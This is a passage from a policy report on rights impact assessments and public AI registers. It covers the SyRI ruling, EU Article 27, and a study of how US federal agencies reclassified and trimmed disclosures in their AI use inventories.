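The two views of rights can lead to the same decision. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud. According to the Spanish consumer organisation CECU (2025), SyRI disproportionately targeted migrants and people on low incomes. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and weighed it against privacy, rather than treating privacy as a right that overrides other aims. They held that the law behind SyRI failed to strike a fair balance, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked.

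Discrimination law uses both views. A European landlord who ranks people by ethnic origin cannot justify doing so as proportionate. A neutral rule that happens to disadvantage one ethnic group is allowed if it serves a legitimate aim and no milder rule would achieve that aim. Address history is a neutral criterion of this kind, so the city would have to show that using it is necessary.

### The right with no field of its own

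The city's completed form records the 15 households and omits the 75. The form complies with the law because Article 27 covers "specific risks of harm" and has no heading for people whose rights a system helps to fulfil. The EU charter, however, recognises rights to housing assistance, education and health care. Like Article 27, HUDERIA is mainly about harm. Canada's questionnaire comes closer because departments must explain which needs the system will meet, but they do not have to state whether it helps to fulfil a right.

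Human rights law also obliges governments to act. Under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights of 1966, states must use as much of their available resources as they can to realise rights such as health and education over time. A school district may be failing in that duty if it turns down a cheap AI tutor that would have taught 500 more children to read. But it would not have to complete an impact assessment for that decision, whereas a district that bought the tutor might.

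The rights form leaves out benefits for a good reason. The business case already covers them, and a minister or supplier promotes them, while the people a system may harm often have nobody to speak for them. If officials could also enter benefits on the rights form, many would use them to excuse the harm.

The business case is a poor substitute because it mostly covers money and staff time. Under a seventh heading, officials could state which right the system helps to fulfil, how many people it helps compared with current practice, and who will be left out. The law could require them to complete the other six headings first and to show that they had looked for a less harmful option, so that they could not use the benefits to excuse harm.

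### What American agencies write about benefits

The United States government asks federal agencies about the benefits of their AI uses, but not about rights. Every year the agencies answer a questionnaire on each use, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the agencies for the president, publishes the answers as an inventory. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, compared the inventories for 2023, 2024 and 2025, which had 710, 2,133 and 3,611 entries.

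They searched the 2,821 answers about benefits in the 2025 edition for words that signal a particular value. An answer could count towards more than one value.

| Value | Examples of the words counted | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | efficient, productivity, workload, faster, save time | 1,260 | 44.7% |
| Accuracy or consistency | accurate, consistent, error | 424 | 15.0% |
| Safety or security | safety, safer, security | 173 | 6.1% |
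| Access to services | access to, accessible, customer service | 160 | 5.7% |
| Equity or fairness | equity, fair | 13 | 0.5% |

Keyword counts are crude. "Veterans get their results sooner" matches nothing on the list, while "staff have access to more data" counts as access to services. "Faster" counts as efficiency even when a patient benefits. At least 28% of the answers contain none of the keywords. Many entries also describe internal tools for tasks such as computer support, where nobody would expect a claim about equity. Agencies also wrote these answers while the Trump administration was closing equity programmes, so some may have avoided the word "equity".

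The gap is still too large for these problems to explain. Even if the search had missed nine out of ten answers about equity or fairness, the true share would be under 5%, about a tenth of the share for efficiency. Answers that mentioned the public usually presented efficiency as a way to speed up services. It may be, but as with the minutes saved by Copilot, someone has to check that the public benefits.

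### How a system leaves the top category

Agencies rate each AI use themselves, and the rating determines how much more they have to disclose about it. In 2024 agencies used separate labels for uses that could significantly affect people's rights and uses that could significantly affect their safety. In 2025 OMB merged the two labels into one category, "high-impact", defined by the same kinds of effects. Agencies had to answer questions about impact assessments, monitoring and appeals only for high-impact uses already in operation.

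The inventory has no permanent identifier for each use, so Das and colleagues had to match entries for the same system themselves. They first linked entries with identical titles, then scored the remaining pairs on how similar their titles and descriptions were, and one of them checked the likely matches by hand. They found 1,332 uses that appeared in both 2024 and 2025.

Agencies had rated 272 of these uses as affecting rights or safety in 2024. A year later, 228 were rated high-impact and 44, about one in six, were not. The share no longer rated high-impact was higher among uses that had been rated as affecting only rights (24 of 102) than among those rated as affecting both rights and safety (14 of 153).

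The agencies rarely explained the change. They moved 16 of the 44 uses into a category for those that OMB presumes are high-impact but the agency judges are not. Agencies must give a written reason for each use in this category. The Justice Department gave the same sentence, a restatement of the definition, for all 32 of its entries there, some of which were not among the 272. Agencies moved the other 28 uses straight to "not high-impact", which requires no reason, and gave none for 18 of them.

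Some of the 44 may have deserved their new rating, and the study cannot show how many. But similar systems got different ratings. The Federal Bureau of Prisons did not rate PATTERN, which scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, as high-impact, but another office in the same department did.

Information also disappears from registers when governments stop asking for it. OMB dropped its 2024 questions on whether a system could act without human involvement and on what the agency had done about unequal performance across demographic groups. The second matters most to vulnerable groups, and OMB dropped it in the same year that the inventory grew by more than two-thirds.

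Agencies also cut detail from their answers or left them blank. In 2024 the Department of Veterans Affairs listed race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status among the inputs to its Care Assessment Needs Score, but in 2025 it left the question blank. The Department of Homeland Security had named bias as a risk of its Hurricane Score, used in managing immigration cases, and reported a process for contesting results. A year later it mentioned only false positives and said the law barred appeals. It retired the system in July 2026.

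Other records became more complete, including those of the Justice Department, which left many answers blank in 2024 but filled in most of them the next year. On four questions that agencies had to answer about the same AI uses in both years, one agency supplied 89% of the new answers and another accounted for 84% of the lost ones. The quality of the record therefore depended more on the agency than on the AI system.

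Das and colleagues worked only from what agencies published, so they cannot tell whether an agency that left a field blank had also neglected the safeguard. They used the files from April 2026. Veterans Affairs later completed its answers for most uses and moved the rest to categories that did not require them. Das and colleagues recommend permanent identifiers, a public log of changed questions, and a stated reason whenever a use enters or leaves the top category.

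### The European register and its own exit

The EU is building a database of high-risk AI systems, where public bodies will have to publish a summary of each rights assessment. ECNL points out that the public will not see entries on policing, migration and border control, and that banks and insurers do not have to publish their summaries. Anyone who wants a full assessment will have to request it under freedom of information law.

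The European rules also let a supplier whose product falls under a high-risk heading declare that it poses no significant risk, in which case the user does not have to carry out a rights assessment. The supplier must still register the product. The original Act would have required the public entry to include a short summary of the supplier's grounds. The 2026 amendments removed that requirement to reduce paperwork, and now only regulators can ask to see the reasoning. Das and colleagues recommend the opposite. Systems that profile individuals do not qualify for this exemption, so the housing software could not use it.

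Registers in other countries have similar weaknesses. Research that Das and colleagues cite found that registers across 72 countries rarely request information about appeals, risks or outside evaluation. Two German registers keep no earlier versions of their entries. Canada is due to replace its first federal register by the end of 2026. Unless identifiers carry over, readers will have the same trouble comparing the two.

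### Counting what people receive

Even a perfect register would mainly list systems. In *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value*, a piece for the Beeck Center at Georgetown University, Sidhu and Merluzzi (2026) propose that governments measure whether people get faster approvals, fewer wrongful denials, shorter waits and less paperwork. They think too much federal AI looks for fraud and too little helps people claim what they are owed, and cite an estimate that eligible Americans miss out on more than $140 billion in federal benefits a year. On this view, a system that catches more fraud but also cuts off eligible people has failed.

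That last claim is too strong if it means any eligible people at all, since caseworkers also cut people off by mistake. The better comparison is with how many caseworkers cut off. But the four measures are sensible, and governments could collect most of them from records they already hold. For the housing software, the city would publish how many households in severe need got a home, how long they waited, and how many ranks staff corrected after a complaint, with separate figures for refugees and disabled applicants. The city would then have evidence for the updates that Article 27 requires when circumstances change, and would avoid the weak measurement that the OECD has found in governments generally.

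The main example in the piece shows how easily such figures can mislead. Wisconsin's licensing department used AI to shorten the wait for the permits that nurses, builders and hairdressers need to work. It issued 35% more licences in 2023 and 2024 than in any earlier two-year period, which Sidhu and Merluzzi link to an estimated $54 million in extra wages from earlier starts. But the increase could also have come from more applicants or extra staff. Introducing the AI for some occupations before others would have shown how much of the rise was due to it. The benefit is also unusually easy to value in this case, because a nurse who starts work three weeks sooner earns three weeks' more pay, whereas a family that gets a home sooner has no comparable gain in income to measure.
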